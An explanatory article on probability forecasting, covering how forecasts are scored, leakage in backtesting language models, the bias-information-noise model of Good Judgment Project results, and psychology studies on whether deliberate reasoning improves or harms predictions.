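# When Reasoning Improves a Forecast and When It Adds Noise

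## Probability forecasts, how they are scored, and what counts as reasoning

A probability forecast states how likely a future event is, as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Meteorologists, intelligence analysts and bettors have long made such forecasts, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now make them too. A forecaster may give a number immediately, or may first take notes, do arithmetic, read, or argue with colleagues. Psychologists have studied for decades whether this extra work makes forecasts more accurate, and computer scientists have recently studied the same question in language models.

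On September 1, 2011, a forecasting contest opened a question on whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Suppose a forecaster, with recent naval quarrels in mind, immediately answers 40%. She then reasons about the question. Such clashes had occurred in about one in five four-month periods, and she sees no sign that this autumn is different, so she lowers her answer to 20%. How can we tell which answer was better?

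Judging a forecasting method requires scoring it on many questions, because a single outcome can mislead. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman, whom the South Korean coast guard had caught fishing illegally, stabbed an officer to death with a shard of glass. The event had happened, so the snap answer of 40% was closer than 20%. Yet *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the contest's best forecasters started at roughly 20% and went lower as quiet weeks passed. On this question, teams trained in probabilistic reasoning did worse than untrained people who worked alone, but over the study's 199 questions, training and teamwork both improved accuracy. An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so a sound method will sometimes look wrong.

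Scoring a forecast also requires numbers. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on the context, and that forecasters who seem to have been wrong can always say the event almost happened or is still coming.

### The Brier score

The usual score goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper from the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

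| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

Moving a forecast from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the score by 0.08 if the event happens and raises it by 0.32 if it does not, so the move improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 80%. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term does not depend on the forecast. The first is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

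Counting right and wrong answers lacks that property. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60%. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both have in effect predicted "yes", so they will be right equally often, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

Published scores come on more than one scale. Brier's older version adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so it ranges from 0 to 2 and its scores are exactly double those in the table. Mellers and her co-authors use it, and on the China Sea question their trained teams averaged 1.44 and the untrained individuals 1.31. Halved, those scores are 0.72 and about 0.66, roughly what a person would get by forecasting 15% and 19% throughout, respectively. Always forecasting 50% earns 0.25 on the halved scale. ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters, now publishes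 a "Brier Index", which Epoch AI describes as running from 0 to 100% and adjusting for question difficulty. A higher score is better on that index, and an uninformed guess gets 50%.

### Calibration, discrimination and base rates

A forecaster can get a poor Brier score through poor calibration or poor discrimination, and the difference matters for judging what reasoning did. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% probability, about 30% of them occur. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

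An example in *Calibeating* separates calibration from discrimination. Rain falls every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half the days that get 50%, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25, because the second never distinguishes wet days from dry ones. A third forecaster who said 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry day would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, with a score of 0.16. Anyone who noticed the pattern could correct those forecasts by reading 60% as 100% and 40% as 0%. Relabelling would not help the forecaster who always says 50%, who would need information about which days will be wet.

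The Brier score splits exactly along these lines. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Then

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + variability.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination (which many papers, including Mellers and colleagues', call resolution) is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share over all questions. Variability depends only on the events and equals *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the fraction that happen. This is why, in an example from Mellers and colleagues, rain is harder to forecast in changeable Philadelphia than in Tucson.

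The fraction *b* is a base rate, meaning how often events of the same kind have happened. The past cases a forecaster uses to calculate it are called the reference class. For the China Sea question, these were earlier four-month periods, and the base rate was about 20%. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate is calibrated but has no discrimination.

Calibration alone can favour that person over a better-informed one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred is elected. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five is elected, a rate of 20% rather than the predicted 10%, so the second forecaster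 looks worse calibrated despite making the more useful forecast. The Brier score gives the second forecaster the better score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

However, skill at forecasting rare events has little effect on the Brier score, because a forecaster who always answers with the base rate already scores 0.0475 on questions with a 5% base rate, compared with 0.25 on coin-flip questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a set with fifty questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips averages about 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but improves modestly on the coin flips, from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10. A Brier score of 0.15 therefore can't be judged good or bad without knowing the questions, and a fair comparison of direct and reasoned answers needs the same questions, asked at the same time.

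### What counts as reasoning

Explicit reasoning here means steps that a forecaster puts into words or numbers before giving the forecast. A direct answer is a forecast given without such steps. The distinction depends on what is written down, so a veteran diplomat's instant answer counts as direct even if it rests on thirty years of experience.

The clearest example of reasoning is a written rationale, which explains in a few sentences or pages why the event is likely or unlikely. Calculation also counts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) discusses a question on whether the price of Brent crude oil futures would pass $115 a barrel by a given date. A numerate forecaster sees that the answer depends partly on how far the price has to move and how often it has moved that far in the same length of time. Arguing with other people is reasoning too.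 In the contest's teams, members shared news articles, disputed the evidence and criticised one another's rationales.

For a language model, the counterpart is its chain of thought, the text it generates before its final answer. A model generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before, so an explanation that follows the probability cannot have influenced the probability.

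The effect of reasoning is also hard to separate from the effect of new information. A team that argues over a question usually finds new articles along the way, so if its forecast improves, the cause may be either the argument or the articles. Researchers can separate the two more easily with models. Yang and colleagues' test, Prophet Arena, gives every model the same news reports and market prices, so any difference between models must come from how they use this material. Each model also gives a short rationale, which the researchers keep, but they score only the probability.

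### The tournaments and the live tests

Most of the evidence on human forecasters comes from one contest. A National Academy of Sciences report urged US intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. The agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), then paid five university-based teams to compete at forecasting world events from 2011 to 2015. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, the questions ranged from pandemics to who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. One team was the Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania. IARPA (2017) later released the project's data, which include millions of forecasts.

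The project is useful because it ran experiments inside the contest. In the first year, it randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone, see the crowd's forecasts, work in a team, or trade in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. That year began with 2,246 participants. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed. Each year the project named its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and moved them into elite teams. The volunteers were not representative of the public because all had a degree, 83% were men, and they had completed about two hours of tests to join. Findings about them may not apply to people with less patience for the task.

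For language models, the main evidence comes from tests that run continuously on questions about the future. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced one such test, *ForecastBench*, which releases 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program writes others from databases, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The organisers occasionally also put 200 of the questions to superforecasters and the general public.

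*FutureEval* describes two tests that Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs side by side. Metaculus gives the major models a simple, fixed prompt on most of its open questions, and it holds tournaments for "bots", programs that outside developers build around a model to search, calculate and reason however they like. One question in 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, was whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, which it was. A panel of experienced human forecasters answers some of the same questions.

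Prophet Arena takes its events from a prediction market, Kalshi, and adds 20 a day. Sport made up 76% of the 1,367 events in the 2025 paper, so its results are better evidence about forecasting sport than about forecasting geopolitics. *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents, which are models that search the web and use other tools on their own. It collects both questions and answers automatically.

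### Why the questions have to be open

In all four tests, nobody knows the answer when the model forecasts. Researchers often use a much faster method called backtesting, in which they ask a model about past events as if they had not happened yet. But if the model's training text describes the outcome, a good forecast may come from memory, a problem known as leakage. Leakage is a particular problem when comparing direct and reasoned answers, because a long chain of thought may give the model more chances to recall what happened.

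Even a faint memory of the outcome distorts a model's Brier score a good deal. Suppose an honest forecast would have been 40% for an event that happened, for a score of 0.36. If a trace of the outcome in the training text moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that, in general, leakage that moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the honest score.

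Developers publish a training cutoff, the date when a model's training text supposedly ends. Paleka and colleagues found that asking only about later events is an unreliable way to keep a model from already knowing the answers. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a presidential meeting in mid-November once they told it that its cutoff was November, though they allow that it could have guessed. Search tools can also reveal later information. When they searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they got articles on US politics, an association that the Capitol riot created only in 2021. The choice of questions can reveal answers too. One earlier collection contained only questions that had already resolved, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by 2024 only if the answer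 was yes.

Researchers also cannot detect leakage just by checking whether a model does better on events before its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have seen the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, probably because models have fresher background knowledge about the period just after training. A backtest deserves much more trust when researchers have an outside reference, such as a comparable model whose training ended before the events, because they can then estimate the leakage and subtract it. When Zhang and Stadie examined five models with suspicious gaps, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested.

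Live questions also have weaknesses. Forecasts must be submitted before the outcome is known. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) left three models out of its ForecastBench results because they would have answered late, when a web search could turn up the outcome. A model can also look skilled without reasoning by copying the current price on a prediction market. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that typical live tests take days or weeks to produce answers, which is why developers keep going back to old questions. Some ForecastBench questions require probabilities for events ten years ahead, and the first of those forecasts can't be scored before the mid-2030s.

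## Testing whether reasoning added information or noise

Once a set of questions has resolved, we can compare the scores of the direct and reasoned answers, but this doesn't explain why one set scored better. Reasoning may have added relevant evidence or random error to the forecasts, and it usually adds some of both. With a little algebra, we can calculate how much of each it added.

### The break-even condition

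Suppose the direct answer to a question is *p* and reasoning changes it by *d*, so that the reasoned answer is *p* + *d*. With the outcome *y* equal to 1 or 0, the Brier score on that question changes by

(*p* + *d* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)² = *d*² − 2*d*(*y* − *p*).

Writing E for the average over many questions gives

change in Brier score = E[*d*²] − 2E[*d*(*y* − *p*)].

The first term is the average squared size of the moves. It is never negative, so every move has a cost. The second term depends on whether the moves went towards the outcomes, because *d*(*y* − *p*) is positive when reasoning raises the forecast of an event that happens or lowers the forecast of one that does not. Reasoning therefore helps only if

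E[*d*(*y* − *p*)] > E[*d*²]/2.

If the moves are unrelated to the outcomes, the second term is zero and the score worsens by E[*d*²]. Random moves of 10 percentage points worsen it by 0.01, and random moves of 20 points worsen it by 0.04.

Reasoning can move forecasts in the right direction on average and still worsen their score. In an invented example, every forecast starts at 0.30, and reasoning raises half of them to 0.50 and lowers the other half to 0.10. The events happen 38% of the time in the raised half and 22% in the lowered half, so both shifts were in the right direction. But E[*d*²] is 0.2² = 0.04, and E[*d*(*y* − *p*)] is 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016, which is less than the 0.02 (half of E[*d*²]) needed to break even.

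| Forecasts (invented figures) | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Direct answers: 0.30 on every question | 0.210 |
| Reasoned answers: 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.218 |
| 40% of each move: 0.38 and 0.22 | 0.2036 |

The last row shows the remedy, which is to keep only part of each move. If the forecaster keeps a share *k*, the score changes by *k*²E[*d*²] − 2*k*E[*d*(*y* − *p*)], and this is lowest when

*k* = E[*d*(*y* − *p*)] / E[*d*²].

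Here *k* is 0.016/0.04, or 0.4. A *k* above one half means the full moves improved the score. Between zero and one half, the reasoning added real information, but the forecaster moved so far in response that she would have scored better by answering at once. At zero or below, she should ignore the reasoning, and above one, she should have moved further.

A forecaster needs to estimate *k* on one set of questions and apply it to another, because a share fitted to a single set will partly reflect chance results in that set. A single share is also crude because it treats weak and strong evidence alike. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that market prices move too much when new evidence is weak and too little when it is strong. If forecasters behave similarly, they should react less to vague rumours and more to decisive news.

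### Checks that need no outcomes

Calculating *k* requires outcomes, which can take months or years to arrive. Some faults show up earlier, in how the forecast moves. A forecaster who expects to say 40% tomorrow should say 40% today, so a rational forecast should not rise or fall on average.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proposed a test of whether people update their forecasts rationally. They measured movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the forecast *p* is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing her mind without becoming surer is probably reacting to signals that carry little information. In Good Judgment Project data on nearly 300 events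 and more than 3,000 forecasters, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. People who revised their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do so on others.

Reasoning can also strengthen a first impression without good reason. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in language models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. A separate model read the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, the belief expressed at each stage. The researchers then measured whether the starting belief predicted the change that followed, which it should not for a rational reasoner. With chain of thought, high beliefs tended to rise and low ones to fall in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, including all 18 that used forecasting questions. The drift on those questions was small. Each step of reasoning widened the gap between a starting belief of 80% and one of 20% by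 about two percentage points on average. Combinations with more predictable drift also had worse Brier scores, but this is a correlation, and a model whose first answers were too cautious would be right to move towards 0% or 100%.

These checks work on averages, and counting how often forecasts rise or fall can mislead. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) considers a question about whether something will happen by a deadline. The forecast may fall from 10% to 9% to 8% as days pass without the event. This is rational because a small chance of a jump to 100% balances the decline. The best forecasters' probabilities on the China Sea question fell in this way until the stabbing in December.

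Forecasts can also pass such a check and still be harmful. In the invented example, the average squared move is 0.04, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.21 to an average of 0.17, so the movement looks rational. We can tell that the reasoner was too sure of herself only by comparing her forecasts with the outcomes.

### Bias, information and noise

Even when outcomes are known, *k* mixes two kinds of improvement. Suppose every direct answer is 40%, reasoning lowers them all to 30%, and 30% of the events happen. The Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.21 and *k* is exactly 1. The reasoning removed a bias, which is an error in the same direction across many forecasts, but it did nothing to distinguish one question from another.

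*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that separates bias from two kinds of variation in forecasts. Information is variation that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is variation that does not. The paper, co-written by the Good Judgment Project's founders, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, introduces the idea with a game. A researcher repeatedly tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which has a base rate of 0.25.

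Suppose forecasters are asked for the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss should say 0.25 every time. One who sees the first toss should say 0.5 after a head and 0 after a tail. Her forecasts have a variance (average squared distance from their mean) of 0.0625, all of which comes from information. A forecaster who sees neither toss and wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0.36, which is bias. If a forecaster knows the coin is fair but mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, her forecasts will also vary between 0 and 0.5, but this variation is noise because the toss she saw has no bearing on the outcome.

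One forecaster hears the results of two coin tosses and believes that both count, though only one does. She forecasts a probability of 1 if both are heads and 0 otherwise. Her forecasts average 0.25, which matches the event's probability, so she has no bias. Their variance is 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcomes (how far the two vary together) is only 0.0625. That much of the variance is information, and the remaining 0.125 is noise.

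The break-even condition uses these same quantities. If she would otherwise have said 0.25 every time, E[*d*²] is the variance of her forecasts and E[*d*(*y* − *p*)] is their covariance with the outcomes. So for an unbiased forecaster who starts from the base rate, reasoning helps if it adds more information than noise. Hers adds half as much information as noise, and her Brier score is 0.25, worse than the 0.1875 she would get by always saying 0.25. The best share of each shift from 0.25 to keep is 0.0625/0.1875, or one third. That would turn her forecasts of 1 and 0 into 0.50 and about 0.17, which are the correct probabilities for someone who can't tell which toss counts, and her score would fall to about 0.167.

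Real events have no coins to inspect, so Satopää and his co-authors imagine a universe of signals, meaning all the past and future evidence for or against an event. The event happens if the relevant signals add up to more than zero. A forecaster picks up some of the relevant signals, mistakes some irrelevant ones for relevant, and may read everything too high or too low. If *Z*\* is the sum that decides the outcome, scaled to have a variance of 1, and *Z* is the forecaster's reading of it, then

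- bias = mean of *Z* − mean of *Z*\*
- information = covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*, from 0 (none) to 1 (omniscience)
- noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*, from 0 upwards.

A standard formula based on the normal curve converts *Z* into a probability. The three quantities are measured on the scale of *Z*, which has no upper or lower limit, because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a strong bias towards either end leaves less room for noise.

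The estimates rest on the assumptions that both sums follow a normal distribution and that the outcomes of different questions are independent. All forecasters in a group are also assumed to have the same expected bias, information and noise, and those levels and the base rate are assumed to be the same for every question. The last assumption is that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Without it the method would fail, because a forecaster who knew how noisy she was would shrink her forecasts accordingly, making them indistinguishable from those of a noise-free forecaster with less information.

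As a result, "noise" here covers more than random wavering. A forecaster who relied on the same irrelevant cue every time would be perfectly consistent and still noisy. Overconfidence also counts as noise in this model, since it spreads forecasts too far from the base rate. The researchers acknowledge that the noise term could also absorb systematic effects that their model leaves out. To check the model, they asked people to predict how computer programs would play a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Some people saw twice as many rounds. Others saw rounds in which the researchers had altered moves, either at random or always from cooperation to betrayal. As expected, the model estimated more information with the extra rounds, more noise with the random changes, and more bias with the one-way changes.

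### What improved forecasts in the Good Judgment Project

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the tournament's three ways of improving forecasts: teamwork, training in probabilistic reasoning, and promoting the best forecasters to elite teams. They analyzed the forecasts that stood 30 days before each question resolved, using only yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days. They swapped yes and no where necessary so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Such changes happened about 19% of the time.

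| Comparison | Brier score | Information | Noise | Gain from less bias | Gain from more information | Gain from less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained → trained | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams: untrained → trained | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.51 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained: individuals → teams | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.21 → 0.32 | 1.07 → 0.74 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
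| Trained: individuals → teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams → superforecasters | 0.14 → 0.08 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.28 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals → superforecasters | 0.19 → 0.08 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 1.02 → 0.28 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

The gains are percentages of the first group's expected Brier score. A group's figures differ between rows because the comparisons use different sets of 87 to 191 questions.

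Less noise was the largest source of improvement in every row. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training mainly to reduce biases such as neglect of base rates. Among people working alone, training left information unchanged, and almost all the gain came from steadier or less extreme forecasts. Working in a team reduced noise but also added information, and it was the only one of the three that clearly reduced bias. Superforecasters had the lowest estimated bias, but the model's estimated probability that they were less biased than trained teams was only 73%.

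The superforecaster rows are weak evidence about how to reason, because the project chose these people for their past scores and very noisy forecasters were very unlikely to qualify. The rows for training and teamwork are better evidence, because the project randomly assigned people to those conditions.

Someone who forecast the base rate, a 19% chance of change, on every question would have scored about 0.15. Individuals working alone did worse than that, with or without training, while trained teams scored between 0.14 and 0.16, depending on the set of questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody knew in advance that the rate would be 19%. Still, the typical individual's departures from the base rate, however well informed, made the forecasts less accurate overall. In the model, an unbiased forecaster who knew her own noise would keep only a share of her reading's departure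 from the average, equal to information/(information + noise). That share is estimated at about 27% for untrained individuals, 33% for trained individuals and 68% for superforecasters.

The split of the gains also depends on a convention, because bias, information and noise interact and the credit each receives depends on which one changes first. In an example in the paper's appendix, forecasters have no information and so much noise that they say 0 or 1 at random, for a Brier score of 0.5. Perfect information alone would not improve their score, because the noise would still make their answers random. Removing the noise first would bring the score to 0.25, and adding perfect information would then bring it to 0. Averaging over all possible orders, as the paper does, credits noise reduction with three quarters of the gain and information with one quarter. This helps explain why superforecasters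 could have nearly twice the information of untrained individuals while information accounted for the smallest part of their advantage.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of ‘Superforecasting’*, written while the research was still under way, Satopää attributed about 50% of the improvement to less noise, 25% to less bias and 25% to more information, as a rule of thumb. The published table fits this only loosely. Noise reduction accounts for 80% to 90% of the gain from training and roughly half of the gain from the other two methods, and added information never accounts for much more than a fifth.

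Language models can also reach similar scores with different combinations of information and noise. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to forecast with different scoring rules as the reward. Two copies reached Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653. Compared with the untrained model, the first had gained more information and the second had shed more noise. A user can reduce some of the noise by asking a model several times and averaging its answers, but cannot recover missing information that way.

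### Running the test

A test of reasoning starts by collecting direct and reasoned answers to the same questions, at the same time and from the same material. This is simple with a language model, because the two answers can come from separate sessions. A person who has already given a quick answer may cling to it, so it is safer to randomly assign people to answer immediately or to reason first.

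Each method should then answer every question several times. If a model gives different answers to an identical prompt, the differences cannot come from the evidence. The average Brier score of the separate answers exceeds the Brier score of their average by exactly the variance among them. Turtel and his co-authors collected five answers to each of 965 questions. Before any training on forecasts, their model had a Brier score of 0.1861 across the separate answers and 0.1788 when they took the median of the five.

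Scatter between runs can by itself determine whether reasoning improves or worsens the Brier score. Suppose that scatter accounts for 0.015 of the average squared move of 0.04 in the invented example. Averaging many runs would cut E[*d*²] to 0.025 and leave E[*d*(*y* − *p*)] at 0.016, above the new break-even point of 0.0125. The Brier score would then improve from 0.210 to 0.203 instead of worsening to 0.218.

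Repeating forecasts also helps avoid giving reasoning too much credit. If the average of five direct answers is as accurate as one reasoned answer, the reasoning may have only reduced random variation. But repetition reveals only the noise that changes from run to run. If a model gives too much weight to the same irrelevant headline every time, its forecasts will look consistent, and the error can be detected only by comparing them with outcomes.

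The last requirement, and the hardest to meet, is enough questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a simulation in which a noisy forecaster beat a perfect one in 24% of tournaments with 50 questions. Even with the 464 questions in Lu's own test, most models' Brier scores had standard errors of 0.010 to 0.014. Much of that uncertainty arises because some questions are harder than others, and comparing two methods question by question on the same questions removes a good part of it.

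The number of questions needed depends on how much the paired differences vary. When Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared step-by-step answers with direct ones, the differences in Brier score had a standard deviation of 0.128. Suppose reasoning truly improves the score by 0.01, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting it with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. The usual formula gives

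*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.128² / 0.01² ≈ 1,300 independent forecasts.

The number of forecasts needed to detect a gain is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. Detecting a gain of 0.02 requires about 320 forecasts, and detecting a gain of 0.005 requires more than 5,000.

Those forecasts have to be independent, and many answers to the same questions are not. Schoenegger and colleagues' figure comes from 391 pairs of forecasts, but four models produced them by answering only 100 questions. When an unlikely event happens, everyone who reasoned their way to a low probability scores worse. The stabbing in the Yellow Sea worsened the trained teams' scores all at once, and we would have learned almost nothing more about training from a thousand more forecasters on that question.

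A standard correction divides the total number of forecasts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of forecasts per question and *r* is the correlation between their score differences. If *r* were 0.5, four models' answers to 100 questions would count as 160 independent forecasts, and more answers to the same questions could not raise that number above 200. With 200 independent forecasts, the smallest gain a researcher could reliably detect would be about 0.025.

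Turtel and colleagues accounted for the overlap by resampling whole questions 2,000 times, keeping each question's five answers together. For the model they trained with the Brier score as its reward, the improvement was 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.031. Even with 965 questions and 4,825 forecasts, the margin of error was about 0.01. Questions about the same war or election can also overlap, and a researcher who suspects this should resample them as a group.

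## When thinking it over helps or harms human forecasters

The best-known evidence that thinking can harm judgment comes from a jam tasting. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams and rate how much they liked each one, then compared the ratings with experts' opinions. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the rest wrote about their choice of university major. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation with the experts was 0.55 for students who had not analysed the jams and 0.11 for those who had.

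In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither. Rating all the attributes also moved students' judgments towards the middle, so they distinguished less between courses.

These were judgments of quality, so no later event could prove a student right or wrong. The jam tasting also had a design weakness, because most students gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams and may have muddled the flavours by then. In an early version, five students gave reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to support a conclusion.

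### Reasons and basketball

The book chapter *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful* describes a similar experiment on real forecasts, which the psychologists Halberstadt and Levine published in 1999. In 1995 and 1996, self-described basketball experts predicted the eight games among the last sixteen teams in the US men's college tournament. One group had to list three reasons for each prediction, while the other was told to follow gut feeling and avoid analysis. The group that listed reasons picked 65.2% of the winners, and the intuitive group picked 70.4%. The betting market's favourites won 78.1% of the time, so both groups would have done better by picking the favourites.

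The gap between the groups was less than half a game in every eight, and a slight preference for picking underdogs could explain all of it. If people had no skill at choosing which underdogs to pick, a group that backed the favourite 86% of the time would get about 70% right, and one that backed it 77% of the time would get about 65%. The second group would be picking less than one extra underdog in every eight games. With only 16 games in the study, the result also depends on how many upsets happened in those two years. In a year with more upsets, picking underdogs would have hurt the reasoners' accuracy less.

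*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the usual starting point for explaining why listing reasons might lead people to pick more underdogs. It argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When they have to explain a judgment, they therefore give reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. A jam taster may mention chunkiness because it is easy to name, and then give it too much weight in her rating, even if it had little to do with her first reaction. A basketball fan may mention a guard's recent scoring streak and forget that the other team has won more games this season. If the streak has no bearing on the result, changing the forecast because of it only adds noise.

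The explanation also requires that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences, which Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) explicitly assume. If the first reaction is poor, reasoning can do much less harm.

The same chapter on basketball reports a study by Tina Kiesler and her team that fits the explanation. They gave people a 25-question exam on basketball and asked them to predict tournament games and explain their picks. Accuracy rose with knowledge up to a point and then fell, and the most knowledgeable people made the worst predictions. Their reasons showed that they relied on specific things they knew about the teams and neglected the teams' past results.

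### Distraction and football

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis went further and argued that people make better complex decisions if they stop thinking about them for a while, because the unconscious mind can weigh more information than the conscious mind. In an early experiment, people read a long list of facts about four imaginary cars, then either thought about which to choose or solved anagrams. The best car was the choice of 60% of those who solved anagrams and 25% of those who thought it over. Picking at random would also give 25%.

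Dijksterhuis and three colleagues then applied the idea to forecasting in *Predicting Soccer Matches After Unconscious and Conscious Thought* (2009). In the first experiment, 352 people rated their own football expertise from 1 to 9 and predicted four matches in the top Dutch league as a home win, an away win or a draw. One group had to answer within 20 seconds. Another thought about the matches for two more minutes, and a third spent those two minutes on a memory task that kept them from thinking about football. The self-rated experts who had done the memory task predicted best. A second experiment, with 116 people and five World Cup matches, found a similar pattern. The Psychologist reported that experts who knew the teams' world rankings predicted better if they had been distracted, which suggested that distraction helped them give due weight to the most useful fact.

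Other psychologists reanalysed the data and found no such effect. The original researchers had divided people into experts and non-experts at a chosen point on the nine-point scale. In the World Cup experiment, distracted experts had an advantage when the dividing line was at 3 but not when it was at 4, the actual median. The critics tried ten dividing lines across the two experiments, and only the original ones reproduced the result. When they used the full scale, distraction did not significantly change how expertise related to accuracy. If distraction had no effect on that relationship, chance would produce patterns at least as strong about one time in seven in the first experiment and one in five in the second.

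Knowledge of the rankings did help in the World Cup experiment, accounting for 9% of the variation in accuracy. How people spent their two minutes explained no further variation. Even without the problem of the dividing line, four or five matches per person would be a weak test.

Later tests have not supported the broader theory either. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, ran four small experiments under the conditions that the theory's supporters considered most favourable, and found no significant benefit from distraction. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, then repeated one of those experiments with 399 students. Each student chose among four cars and among four apartments, once after deliberating and once after a three-minute word search. The best option had nine desirable features out of twelve, and the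 worst had three. Students chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the word search, a difference small enough to be chance. In six earlier experiments by supporters of the theory, the figures were 31% after deliberating and 62% after distraction.

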